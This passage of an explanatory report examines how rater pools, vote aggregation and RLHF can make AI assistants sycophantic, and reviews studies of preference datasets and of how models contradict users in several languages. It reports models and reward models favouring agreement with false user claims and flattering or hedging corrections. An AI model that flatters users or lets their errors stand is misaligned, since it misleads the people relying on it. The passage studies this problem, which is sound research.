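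### Two groups in one pool

Suppose a company's pool contains two groups, and it wants to know how their shares affect the label. In this invented example, raters in the first group prefer the blunt correction to the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and raters in the second group do so 40% of the time. If a share s of the judgements comes from the first group, the correction wins at a rate of

0.70s + 0.40(1 − s) = 0.40 + 0.30s

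This passes one half when s is one third. Below that share, the pool as a whole prefers the false answer.

The gentle correction does better with both groups. Suppose the first group prefers it to the agreeing answer 80% of the time and the second group 70% of the time. Its overall rate is then 0.70 + 0.10s, where s is the first group's share of the raters.

| Share of first group | Blunt correction wins: one rater | Blunt correction wins: majority of three | Gentle correction wins: one rater | Gentle correction wins: majority of three |
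|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 44% | 72% | 81% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% | 70% | 78% | 88% |

The majority columns apply if the company draws three raters at random from the pool for each pair. If a randomly drawn rater chooses the correction with probability p, at least two of the three choose it with probability 3p² − 2p³.

Any mix of the two groups would prefer the gentle correction to the agreeing answer, because even a pool of only second-group raters would choose the correction 70% of the time. The choice of raters therefore matters much less if the assistant already corrects people kindly.

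Collecting more votes on each pair doesn't make the label depend less on the pool. The gap grows with five raters instead of three, with the blunt correction winning 43% of the time when the first group's share is 20% and 75% of the time when it is 80%. Extra votes reduce random variation, so the label reflects the pool's preference more reliably, which is a problem if the pool differs from the people who will use the assistant.

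The share s is the first group's fraction of all judgements, not of all raters. A company could hire equal numbers from both groups and still have an s of 0.8 if the first group works four times as fast.

The 30-point gap between the groups over the blunt correction is also an assumption, and good instructions might make it much smaller. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), researchers guided raters to focus on the substance of answers and collected written reasons for their choices. A language model classified the reasons, and only 5.9% mentioned style, while 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. These figures could understate the effect of tone, because raters may not notice that it influenced them or may not admit it after such guidance.

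### Removing raters

Companies also change the mix when they drop raters who seem unreliable. In the pool where 80% of judgements come from the first group, most raters prefer the blunt correction to the agreeing answer. Members of the first group side with that majority 70% of the time, and members of the second group 40% of the time. If the company drops people who often disagree with the majority, it will lose a larger share of the second group, and the remaining judgements will show more agreement than the full pool had.

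Checking for agreement can also miss a bias that most raters share, because raters with the same bias tend to agree with each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can cause such a bias.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked instead for raters whose own ratings were inconsistent. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. A request counted as harmful if most of its raters scored it above 50. When they removed the more inconsistent raters, the classification changed for 18.6% of requests. They also simulated small pools by drawing five raters for each request. Compared with draws from all the raters, the classification changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they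 drew only from the less consistent half.

The verdicts flipped because the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.19 points more harmful on average, enough to push many scores past a fixed cutoff. If raters had instead chosen the more harmful of two requests, a uniform 13-point shift would not have changed their choices, so the 18.6% figure does not estimate how many preference pairs would flip.

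The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variation in each person's scores within a theme with the variation in random sets of that person's scores. Someone who gives a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 looks less consistent by this measure than someone who gives both 90. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have drawn finer distinctions, which would help explain why their average scores were lower.

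Age, sex, race, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in raters' consistency, so the filter probably did not work by removing one demographic group. The filter would also keep raters who consistently apply an unusual standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. If people from two cultures understand the word differently, removing inconsistent raters would not remove that difference.

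### From choices to scores

A reward model must turn these choices into a score for each answer. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Reversing the formula gives the score difference that fits a win rate of p:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

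If an answer wins 50% of its comparisons with another, the two answers get the same score. When the first group provides 20% of the judgements, the blunt correction beats the agreeing answer 46% of the time and scores 0.16 below it. When the first group provides 80%, the blunt correction wins 64% of the time and scores 0.58 above the agreeing answer. The gentle correction scores above the agreeing answer in both cases, by 0.94 at the 20% share and 1.27 at the 80% share.

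These figures assume that the company trains on every individual choice. If it trains on the majority vote of three raters instead, the blunt correction's differences become −0.24 and 0.87. Majority voting exaggerates the pool's preference in either direction.

The scores don't show which raters chose which response. A 46% win rate for the correction could come from a pool of people who are all nearly indifferent, or from one where 46% would always choose the correction and 54% never would. The reward model learns the same difference of −0.16 from both pools, although that score doesn't match any individual's preference in the second.

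Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that when hidden context affects raters' choices, standard preference learning in effect combines those choices by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others. They showed that this can have counterintuitive results.

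An invented case with all three answers shows how. Suppose 60% of raters want the truth told kindly, and rank the gentle correction first, the blunt one second and the agreeing answer last. The other 40% dislike contradiction, and rank the agreeing answer first, the gentle correction second and the blunt one last. If the company compares each pair equally often, the win rates are as follows:

| Answer | Against gentle | Against blunt | Against agreeing | Total |
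|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle correction | – | 100% | 60% | 160 |
| Agreeing answer | 40% | 40% | – | 80 |
| Blunt correction | 0% | – | 60% | 60 |

The agreeing answer ranks above the blunt correction, although 60% of raters prefer the blunt correction when they compare the two. The blunt correction loses every comparison with the gentle one, which lowers its score. A Bradley-Terry model that gives each answer a single score would put them in the same order. A reward model trained on this pool would favour gentle corrections, but if the assistant wrote only a blunt correction and an agreeing answer, the model would give the false, agreeing answer the higher score.

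### From scores to answers

Further training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to write the blunt correction and the agreeing answer, and writes nothing else. With β at 5, the scores from the invented pools lead it to choose the correction 31% of the time if the first group supplied 20% of the judgements, and 95% of the time if it supplied 80%. The raters' own rates were 46% and 64%.

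If the assistant can also write the gentle correction, and starts out equally likely to write each of the three replies, it writes the gentle one at least 96% of the time with either pool. A small difference between pools would then have little effect on whether the teacher hears that he is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, not between two blunt corrections, can shift the scores towards agreement. They also show that training has little agreement to amplify if the model already corrects the user almost every time. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

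Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common for those questions and correction more common for the rest.

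The experiment doesn't show why some questions favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that spare the user embarrassment, or that some may share the user's mistake, but the study did not examine the raters.

### Models trained on different judgements

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether the mix of raters changes a finished model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany score answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. They then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

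The models behaved slightly differently depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242.

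Because participants scored answers one at a time, these effects could reflect some raters' general leniency as well as different views of particular answers. The experiment did not compare models trained on German ratings with models trained on American ratings, or measure whether any model became more willing to contradict users.

The way Ali and colleagues combined ratings had a larger effect than the choice of rater group. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and training only on answers whose raters all agreed lowered it by 0.039. Requiring full agreement left little to train on, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers. Having less data was probably not the only reason majority voting did worse, since averaging also leaves just one rating per answer.

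An experiment at Meta measured agreement with users, but used a language model in place of human raters. It appears in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which separately examines human preference data. The researchers gave the judging model two written rubrics for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. One rubric emphasised the value and the other emphasised its opposite. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting scores, then tested how often each copy agreed with users when it should have challenged them.

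After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.93% with the opposite rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about two points. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, which is consistent with training gradually amplifying a preference in the scores.

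Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. Its rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Another language model had written these rubrics from the names of the values, and its instructions did not mention sycophancy. A company that has its judge reward supportive answers could therefore unintentionally discourage even gentle corrections.

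The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so the result shows what can happen in one small model but doesn't measure how often it happens in commercial assistants. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some of the emphasised rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

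## Whether preference datasets reward or punish contradiction

Training can amplify a preference for agreement only if the raters' choices contain one. Researchers can look for it in published preference pairs by checking how often raters preferred the answer that sided with the user. So far they have found a slight preference for agreement that varies a good deal between datasets. It is much less clear whether the raters' nationality is related to this variation.

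### Agreement as a predictor of choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They took 15,000 pairs in which raters had picked the more helpful answer, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features. It judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, more polite, friendlier or more authoritative, and which agreed better with what the user believed or wanted. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the rater's choice from these comparisons:

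P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more of it, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The regression predicted the choice correctly on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no feature had a large effect. If two answers differed in only one feature, the one with the feature raters favoured won at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. When Sharma and colleagues left out part of the data or one of the features, agreement remained among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

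The regression included politeness and friendliness as separate variables, so the effect of agreement is not just an effect of kind wording, at least as far as GPT-4 could distinguish them. Truthfulness was also a separate variable, which makes the result hard to apply to the schoolteacher's worksheet. The answer that praises his claim about the Great Wall gains from agreeing with him and loses from being false, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. GPT-4 also did not record whether the user was right, and raters do no harm by preferring agreement with a correct claim, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun.

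In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed them, keeping the best of 4,096 drafts for each. Five crowdworkers then compared each answer with a correction that explained the mistake. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise. The crowdworkers did not hold the beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose the false answer, they were probably fooled more often than they were trying to spare someone's feelings.

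The researchers also scored the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices. The persuasive falsehood scored higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The bare corrections may have scored badly because they sounded curt or taught the user nothing. The crowdworkers never judged them, so this part of the test provides little evidence about how people react to bluntness.

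### Comfort and hedging in advice

The misconceptions all had a factual answer, but requests for personal advice often don't. Cheng and colleagues used their ELEPHANT test to compare the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. About two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM.

The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest only steps that left the user's situation unchanged. Raters therefore showed no clear preference for answers that failed to challenge the user. Validation and indirectness are mostly matters of wording, so a gentle correction could satisfy these raters.

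The absence of a difference is weak evidence, though. Cheng and colleagues tested the preferred and rejected answers as two unrelated groups, which is less likely to detect small differences than comparing the two answers to each request. They also did not include moral endorsement, the behaviour closest to telling someone that he was right to quarrel with his brother. 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built on AI feedback.

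In *ELEPHANT*, the later conference version of the paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) still conclude that preference datasets reward this kind of face-saving. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, this version covers four datasets, and the differences are small. *ELEPHANT* also acknowledges that indirectness may fit the politeness norms of some cultures and make answers less clear in others. An overall preference for hedging in pooled data may therefore combine ratings from people who find it considerate and people who find it evasive.

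### Telling fair agreement from flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to solve the problem of users who are right. Their grader, a language model with detailed instructions and examples, first assesses each claim in the user's message. It gives the claim one of seven labels:

- valid;
- partially valid;
- invalid, if evidence refutes it;
- unsupported, if it lacks solid evidence;
- contested, if experts or reasonable people disagree;
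- religious or value-based;
- unverifiable, as with most statements about the user's own life.

The instructions' example of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall is visible from space, which is close to the schoolteacher's mistake. The grader also notes how open the user seems to criticism and how much harm a wrong response could do.

It then rates the assistant's answer on a scale of agreeability from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Finally, it combines the two assessments. An answer that fails to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and one that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. If the teacher had written that the wall is too narrow to see from the Moon, answering "That is wrong" would be inappropriate pushback.

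The agreeability scale partly mixes directness with disagreement, because a soft challenge scores higher than a strong one. If a rater prefers the softer of two corrections, the data show a preference for the more agreeable answer, even though both tell the user he is wrong. The separate verdict on inappropriate agreement is a better measure of whether raters let errors stand.

To validate the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers, or 92%. In all of the other 24, it marked inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers did not, so it somewhat overestimates sycophancy. On another 99 examples, it matched five experts 92 times. When it also had to classify the fault as too much agreement or too much pushback, it matched them 88 times.

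### A small preference for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the grader on samples from three datasets, keeping only conversations where the user made at least one claim. They measured the agreeability gap, which is how often the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus how often it agreed less. In Community Alignment, raters chose one answer out of four, so each choice counts as three comparisons.

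| Dataset | Agreeability gap | Preferred answer agrees more | Preferred answer agrees less | Tie | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and they make the gaps look smaller. Without ties, the more agreeing answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The many ties in Community Alignment therefore explain only part of its small gap, since its raters hardly favoured the more agreeing answer even when there was one.

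The gaps shrink further when the count includes only mistakes. The next table shows how often exactly one of the two answers had a fault, and which answer raters preferred.

| Dataset | Inappropriate agreement: preferred | Inappropriate agreement: rejected | Inappropriate pushback: preferred | Inappropriate pushback: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
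| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The net preference for inappropriate agreement was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The net preference against inappropriate pushback was 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points, respectively.

When only one of two answers contained inappropriate pushback, Chatbot Arena voters rejected it about 74% of the time, compared with about 45% when only one contained inappropriate agreement. Face could explain the difference, since people dislike being contradicted but not being flattered. Voters' knowledge could also explain it, because a voter who is right can see that an assistant's objection is mistaken, while a voter who is wrong has no reason to suspect an assistant that agrees with him.

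Much of the preference for agreement in these figures concerns claims that deserve it, so the figures don't support the simple theory that raters like flattery and training teaches assistants to supply it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an assistant could still learn from such data to associate agreement with reward whether or not the user is right, but they did not train a model on these pairs to test this.

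### Where users are wrong

The three datasets differ most in how raters responded when users made doubtful claims.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
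| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morals or relationships. For example, a man might insist that his sister is legally obliged to lend him money and ask for help with an angry letter. In such cases, Chatbot Arena's voters showed a 23.4-point preference for the answer that agreed more with the user, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the one that agreed less.

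This category is less precise than its name implies. The grader gave each conversation the validity label of its worst claim, and a conversation could belong to several subjects at once. Users made two or more claims on average, so some conversations in the category may combine a false factual claim with a reasonable one about a relationship.

Community Alignment's raters did not always favour agreement the least. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5% in Chatbot Arena, +4.1% in Community Alignment and +6.7% in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters apparently accepted contradiction when the user seemed open to it. When the user's claim was valid, raters in all three datasets favoured agreement more strongly if the user seemed closed to criticism than if the user seemed open to it.

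The effect of the stakes also differed across datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8% when little depended on the claim to 16.3% when a lot did. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. People who bring their own problems to Arena may want support most when the problem is serious, while a paid worker playing the user may find it easier to be sensible because the problem isn't theirs. This is only a guess, because the two groups did not rate the same conversations.

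### Whether nationality explains the contrast

HH-RLHF's raters mostly lived in the United States, while Community Alignment's came from five countries, but this difference alone doesn't show that Americans want agreement and people elsewhere don't. If that is true, the American raters in Community Alignment should have preferences similar to those of the American raters in HH-RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues published two breakdowns that help test this. One covers only the 3,144 choices in the English part of Community Alignment. The agreeability gap there was +0.7%, even smaller than in the whole dataset, so the other languages do not explain why the overall gap is small. But people in several countries could have worked in English, so this breakdown does not isolate Americans.

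The other breakdown covers only raters in the United States. Five of its categories also appear in the study's main comparison.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment, all countries | Community Alignment, US only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +4.1% | +3.4% |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1% | +3.1% | −1.3% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +1.1% | −4.4% |
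| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +3.3% | +5.0% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6% | −1.5% | −3.5% |

In every row, the American raters in Community Alignment were much closer to that dataset as a whole than to the mostly American raters in HH-RLHF. They are part of the whole, so some resemblance is inevitable. But if being American produced a gap of 10 or 15 points, it should have shown up here. The results on invalid moral claims also fit the theory poorly, because HH-RLHF's gap of +3.4% was much closer to Community Alignment's than to Chatbot Arena's.

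The American results are also mixed. Of the 16 categories with more than 100 comparisons, seven had positive gaps and nine had negative ones. American raters favoured the more agreeing answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, such as the teacher's, but favoured the less agreeing one by 14.2 points on contested claims about the user. They might dislike flattery but not recognise false facts, in which case ignorance would be a better explanation than courtesy.

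Even these two figures are uncertain. The −14.2% comes from 267 comparisons but only about 89 choices, because each choice produces three comparisons. The margin of error would be about 9 points either way if all the comparisons were independent, and about 15 if the three from each choice contained no more information than one. With the larger margin, the true gap could be zero. For the +10.1%, based on 375 comparisons, the corresponding margins are 7 and 12 points. With 16 categories, a few large gaps could also arise by chance.

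The evidence counts against nationality as the main reason for the differences between datasets, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report separate results only for the United States, and without matching figures for France, Italy, Brazil and India, we can't tell whether those results are distinctively American. Figures by age, gender and education are missing too. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues compared groups of raters, although PRISM's profiles would have made that possible for part of the advice data.

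### Other differences between the datasets

One likely explanation is the rater's role, since Arena's voters ask for themselves, while HH-RLHF's workers played the part of a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's raters may have considered values more deliberately than someone who simply votes for the answer he likes. An Arena visitor who describes a family quarrel has his own face at stake, which might explain why agreement did so well on invalid moral claims. But Community Alignment's raters also wrote many of their own requests, so the role can't be the whole explanation.

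How the answers were generated probably matters too. An Arena vote usually compares two different models. If the stronger model also validates users more, its wins count as wins for agreement, even if voters chose it for its clearer explanations. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for 22 other features, but the agreeability gap has no such adjustment. Community Alignment's deliberately varied answers could differ over religion or ambition and still treat the user's claim the same way, and the grader found no difference in agreeability in 70% of comparisons.

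This also makes one of the study's figures hard to interpret. Community Alignment's raters chose an answer that was more agreeing than the other three only 5.3% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean they rejected flattery, because many sets of four had no single most agreeing answer. If 21% of the sets had one, raters choosing at random would have picked it about 5.3% of the time.

Users also made different kinds of claims. About 92% of HH-RLHF conversations contained factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Users described themselves in 37% of Community Alignment conversations and 13% of HH-RLHF conversations. This affects the overall gaps between the datasets but can't fully explain them, because they persist when comparing only one kind of claim. Claims of the same kind could still differ. A user who overrates his poem and one who overrates his chances in a lawsuit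 might both count as making contested claims about themselves.

The grader is another source of uncertainty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as graders, and the gap was positive in every dataset with both: 7.1% to 10.6% in HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5% to 3.4% in Community Alignment. The overall pattern therefore doesn't depend on one grader. But when two graders judged the same pair from HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, they agreed on which answer was more validating, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time (kappa 0.29 to 0.41).

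The graders also disagreed about inappropriate agreement more often than expected from the validation. The main grader matched the human majority on 92% of the validation examples, but it matched the other two models on only 71% and 78% of the answers in the preference data. Everyday conversations may be harder to judge than the examples researchers chose for validation. Random grading errors tend to shrink the measured gaps, but systematic errors could create a gap in a small category. The repeated analysis did not check for this because it covered only the overall figures.

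All the grader's instructions were in English, although most of Community Alignment is not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the social consequences of disagreement differ between cultures and that their results reflect English-language norms of directness. The grader might mistake a tactful Italian objection for neutrality. The tiny gap in the English part suggests that such mistakes did not produce the overall result, but the mistakes could still hide a real difference between countries.

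Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative pools of raters as one way to capture preferences against flattery. That may be good advice, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters, because Community Alignment also differs from the other datasets in its answers and instructions.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether nationality matters, researchers would have to show people in several countries the same pairs of answers with the same instructions. They would also have to vary accuracy and bluntness separately, which is possible if the user is sometimes right.

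| Assistant's answer | The teacher says the wall is visible from the Moon | The teacher says it is not |
|---|---|---|
| "That is wrong," followed by a reason | Accurate and blunt | Inaccurate and blunt |
| A friendly contradiction with the same reason | Accurate and gentle | Inaccurate and gentle |
| A friendly answer that agrees | Inaccurate | Accurate |

When the teacher is wrong, the most informative comparisons are between the agreeing answer and each of the two corrections. In the last section's invented pool, the blunt correction does 10 points worse than the gentle one with the first group and 30 points worse with the second. That 20-point difference is the group-by-directness interaction, and none of the three preference studies measured it. The two groups also differ by 10 points on the gentle correction, which would need another explanation, such as a dislike of any contradiction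 or different beliefs about the wall.

To separate the effect of raters' ideas about politeness from the effect of their knowledge, the researchers could tell half the raters which claims are true. If two countries' ratings differ only among the raters who weren't told, the difference is not about politeness, because a dislike of contradiction would also affect the ratings of those who were told.

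Such an experiment needs many more judgements than the American categories contain. Suppose each judgement comes from a different person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two countries in how much bluntness counts against a correction, researchers would need about 780 judgements of each correction in each country. Having each person judge several pairs would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

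Showing every rater the same English sentences keeps the pairs identical, but many raters would be judging tone in a foreign language. Translating the sentences avoids that problem but can make blunt and gentle wording more alike. The experiment would probably need both versions, with native speakers writing the answers in each local language and other native speakers checking how blunt they sound.

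Moral claims need a different design, because people in two countries may disagree about who is in the wrong. For a later version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues took quarrels from Reddit in which readers had sided with the poster, and had a model retell each one from the other person's point of view. The assistants they tested cleared both parties in 48% of the quarrels. Raters could likewise judge answers to both versions of each quarrel. If people in one country prefer the agreeing answer whichever party is asking, they are rewarding agreement. If they prefer it for only one party, they are taking a side, and their choices reflect their moral views more than their sense of what is polite.

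Researchers could get a rough first answer without hiring anyone. Community Alignment records each rater's country and includes many prompts that at least ten people judged. Where people from different countries judged the same answers, researchers could use the grader to compare how often each country's raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user. But the answers were not written to differ in bluntness, so this comparison would show at most who prefers agreement, not who minds being told plainly that they are wrong.

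## How assistants contradict users in different languages

If raters with different norms shape how an assistant disagrees, it might correct people differently depending on the language they write in. Several studies, most from 2026, have tested how the same models handle mistaken or doubtful claims in different languages. They found large differences, but these did not always match how speakers of those languages tend to disagree with each other.

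### Softer corrections in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is the most detailed study of wording. It turned the wrong answers to translated exam questions into false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years. It used 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba) and tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

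Each model received the false statements in three kinds of request. In the first, a user asked directly whether the statement was true. In the second, a student asked for search terms or study resources about it, and in the third, a professor asked for academic papers on it. Like the schoolteacher with the worksheet, the student and the professor want help with something else and haven't asked whether they are right.

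Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the phrases in each answer that contradicted or supported the statement. It counted "is false" as explicit refutation and "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" as indirect pushback. It also marked praise and confirmation.

When the student or the professor asked, the models pushed back in 65.3% of answers. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that pushed back did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models used explicit refutation less often in these languages than in English. Across all five languages, 29.4% of answers contained both pushback and affirmation, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%.

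The researchers note that the indirectness fits the usual view of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as high-context and English and German speakers as low-context. The praise fits that view much less well. Five of the seven models praised the user's statement most in Hindi, although research on human conversation describes compliments as common in American English and more restrained in South and East Asia. If the models had simply picked up Hindi speakers' manners, they should not have been more flattering in Hindi.

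Lack of knowledge explains only part of the models' failure to contradict false statements. They did so more often when asked directly whether the statements were true, so they could often recognise errors they let pass in the other requests. Starting the models' answers with "Wait a minute", in English or in the user's language, also increased pushback, though it sometimes led them to reject true statements.

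The labels are a bigger concern. Two native speakers of each language checked 200 lines of the answers. Gemini's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.67 in Yoruba, 0.73 in German, 0.75 in Hindi and Chinese, and 0.78 in English. Gemini did no worse in Hindi than in German, so its errors probably don't explain the gap between those two languages. However, the native speakers who checked languages other than English started from labels that the lead annotator had proposed after reading an English translation. They sometimes changed these labels, but the distinction between explicit and indirect was still based largely on how the answers read in English.

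One of the study's Hindi examples of indirect pushback translates as "I would like to correct one small thing". Many readers would take that as a direct correction with a polite opening. The gentle correction of the worksheet might count as indirect too.

### Whether readers notice

To test whether indirect pushback works, the same researchers showed the models' answers to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the answers in those languages did not consistently sound natural. Participants rated how accurate a false statement was, read an answer to the student's request, and rated the statement again.

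Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered ratings of the false statement's accuracy. English speakers judged the statement inaccurate in 46.7% of ratings after explicit refutation, compared with 28.7% after purely indirect pushback. The figures for German speakers were almost the same. Even explicit refutation often failed, partly because answers to such requests averaged 46.7 lines, with only two or three lines of pushback.

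Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only answers that significantly changed minds affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. This could mean that Chinese readers are better at noticing a tactful correction, but the evidence is weak. If the 300 people were spread evenly over three languages and four kinds of answer, each combination had about 25 participants. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the others.

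### A more formal user in Hindi

Softer wording can still convey the truth, so a separate question is whether models agree with mistaken users more often in some languages. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) adapts Beacon, an English test in which a model reads a user's claim and chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that is better founded.

Sattigeri ran 50 prompts in English and Hindi on four small open models: Qwen 2.5-Coder 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models picked the agreeing answer for 0% to 8% of the English prompts and 16% to 21.7% of the Hindi ones. Each model's gap was between 12 and 16 percentage points, and it was largest for requests for advice in every model except Llama.

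The Hindi prompts were culturally adapted rather than literally translated. Sattigeri also gave the Qwen model literal translations to separate the effect of language from that of adaptation. The model picked the agreeing answer for none of the English prompts, one of the literal translations (2%) and eight of the adapted prompts (16%). Sattigeri concludes that cultural adaptation accounts for most of the gap.

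However, the adaptation often changed little except the user's tone. In one prompt, the user believes Mumbai is the capital of India. The literal Hindi version uses an everyday phrase for "I think", while the adapted version uses a more formal phrase for "I believe". The formal phrase also sounds surer, as Sattigeri notes about another prompt. The model may have deferred to a confident, educated-sounding user rather than to anything specifically Indian. An English version with the same change of tone could have tested this, but the study did not include one.

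A user's manner also matters when the language stays the same. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), users challenged models' answers to economics questions, and the models generally gave in more often to an assertive user than to a neutral one, and most often to an expert in the field.

The small number of prompts is another problem, since the estimated effect of adaptation is based on a difference of seven prompts. At least one prompt is also flawed, because the user correctly says that India has 28 states and the test treats "India has only 28 states" as the sycophantic answer. The agreement figures are meant to show that the prompts are clear, but they equal exactly 100% minus each model's sycophancy rate, so they may not measure the annotators' agreement at all.

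However, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), cited in *Pushback in a Haystack*, found that models corrected false assumptions in health questions more often in Hindi than in English. Models may defer more to Hindi speakers on some subjects, but these results don't show that they do so in general.

### Languages with little training data

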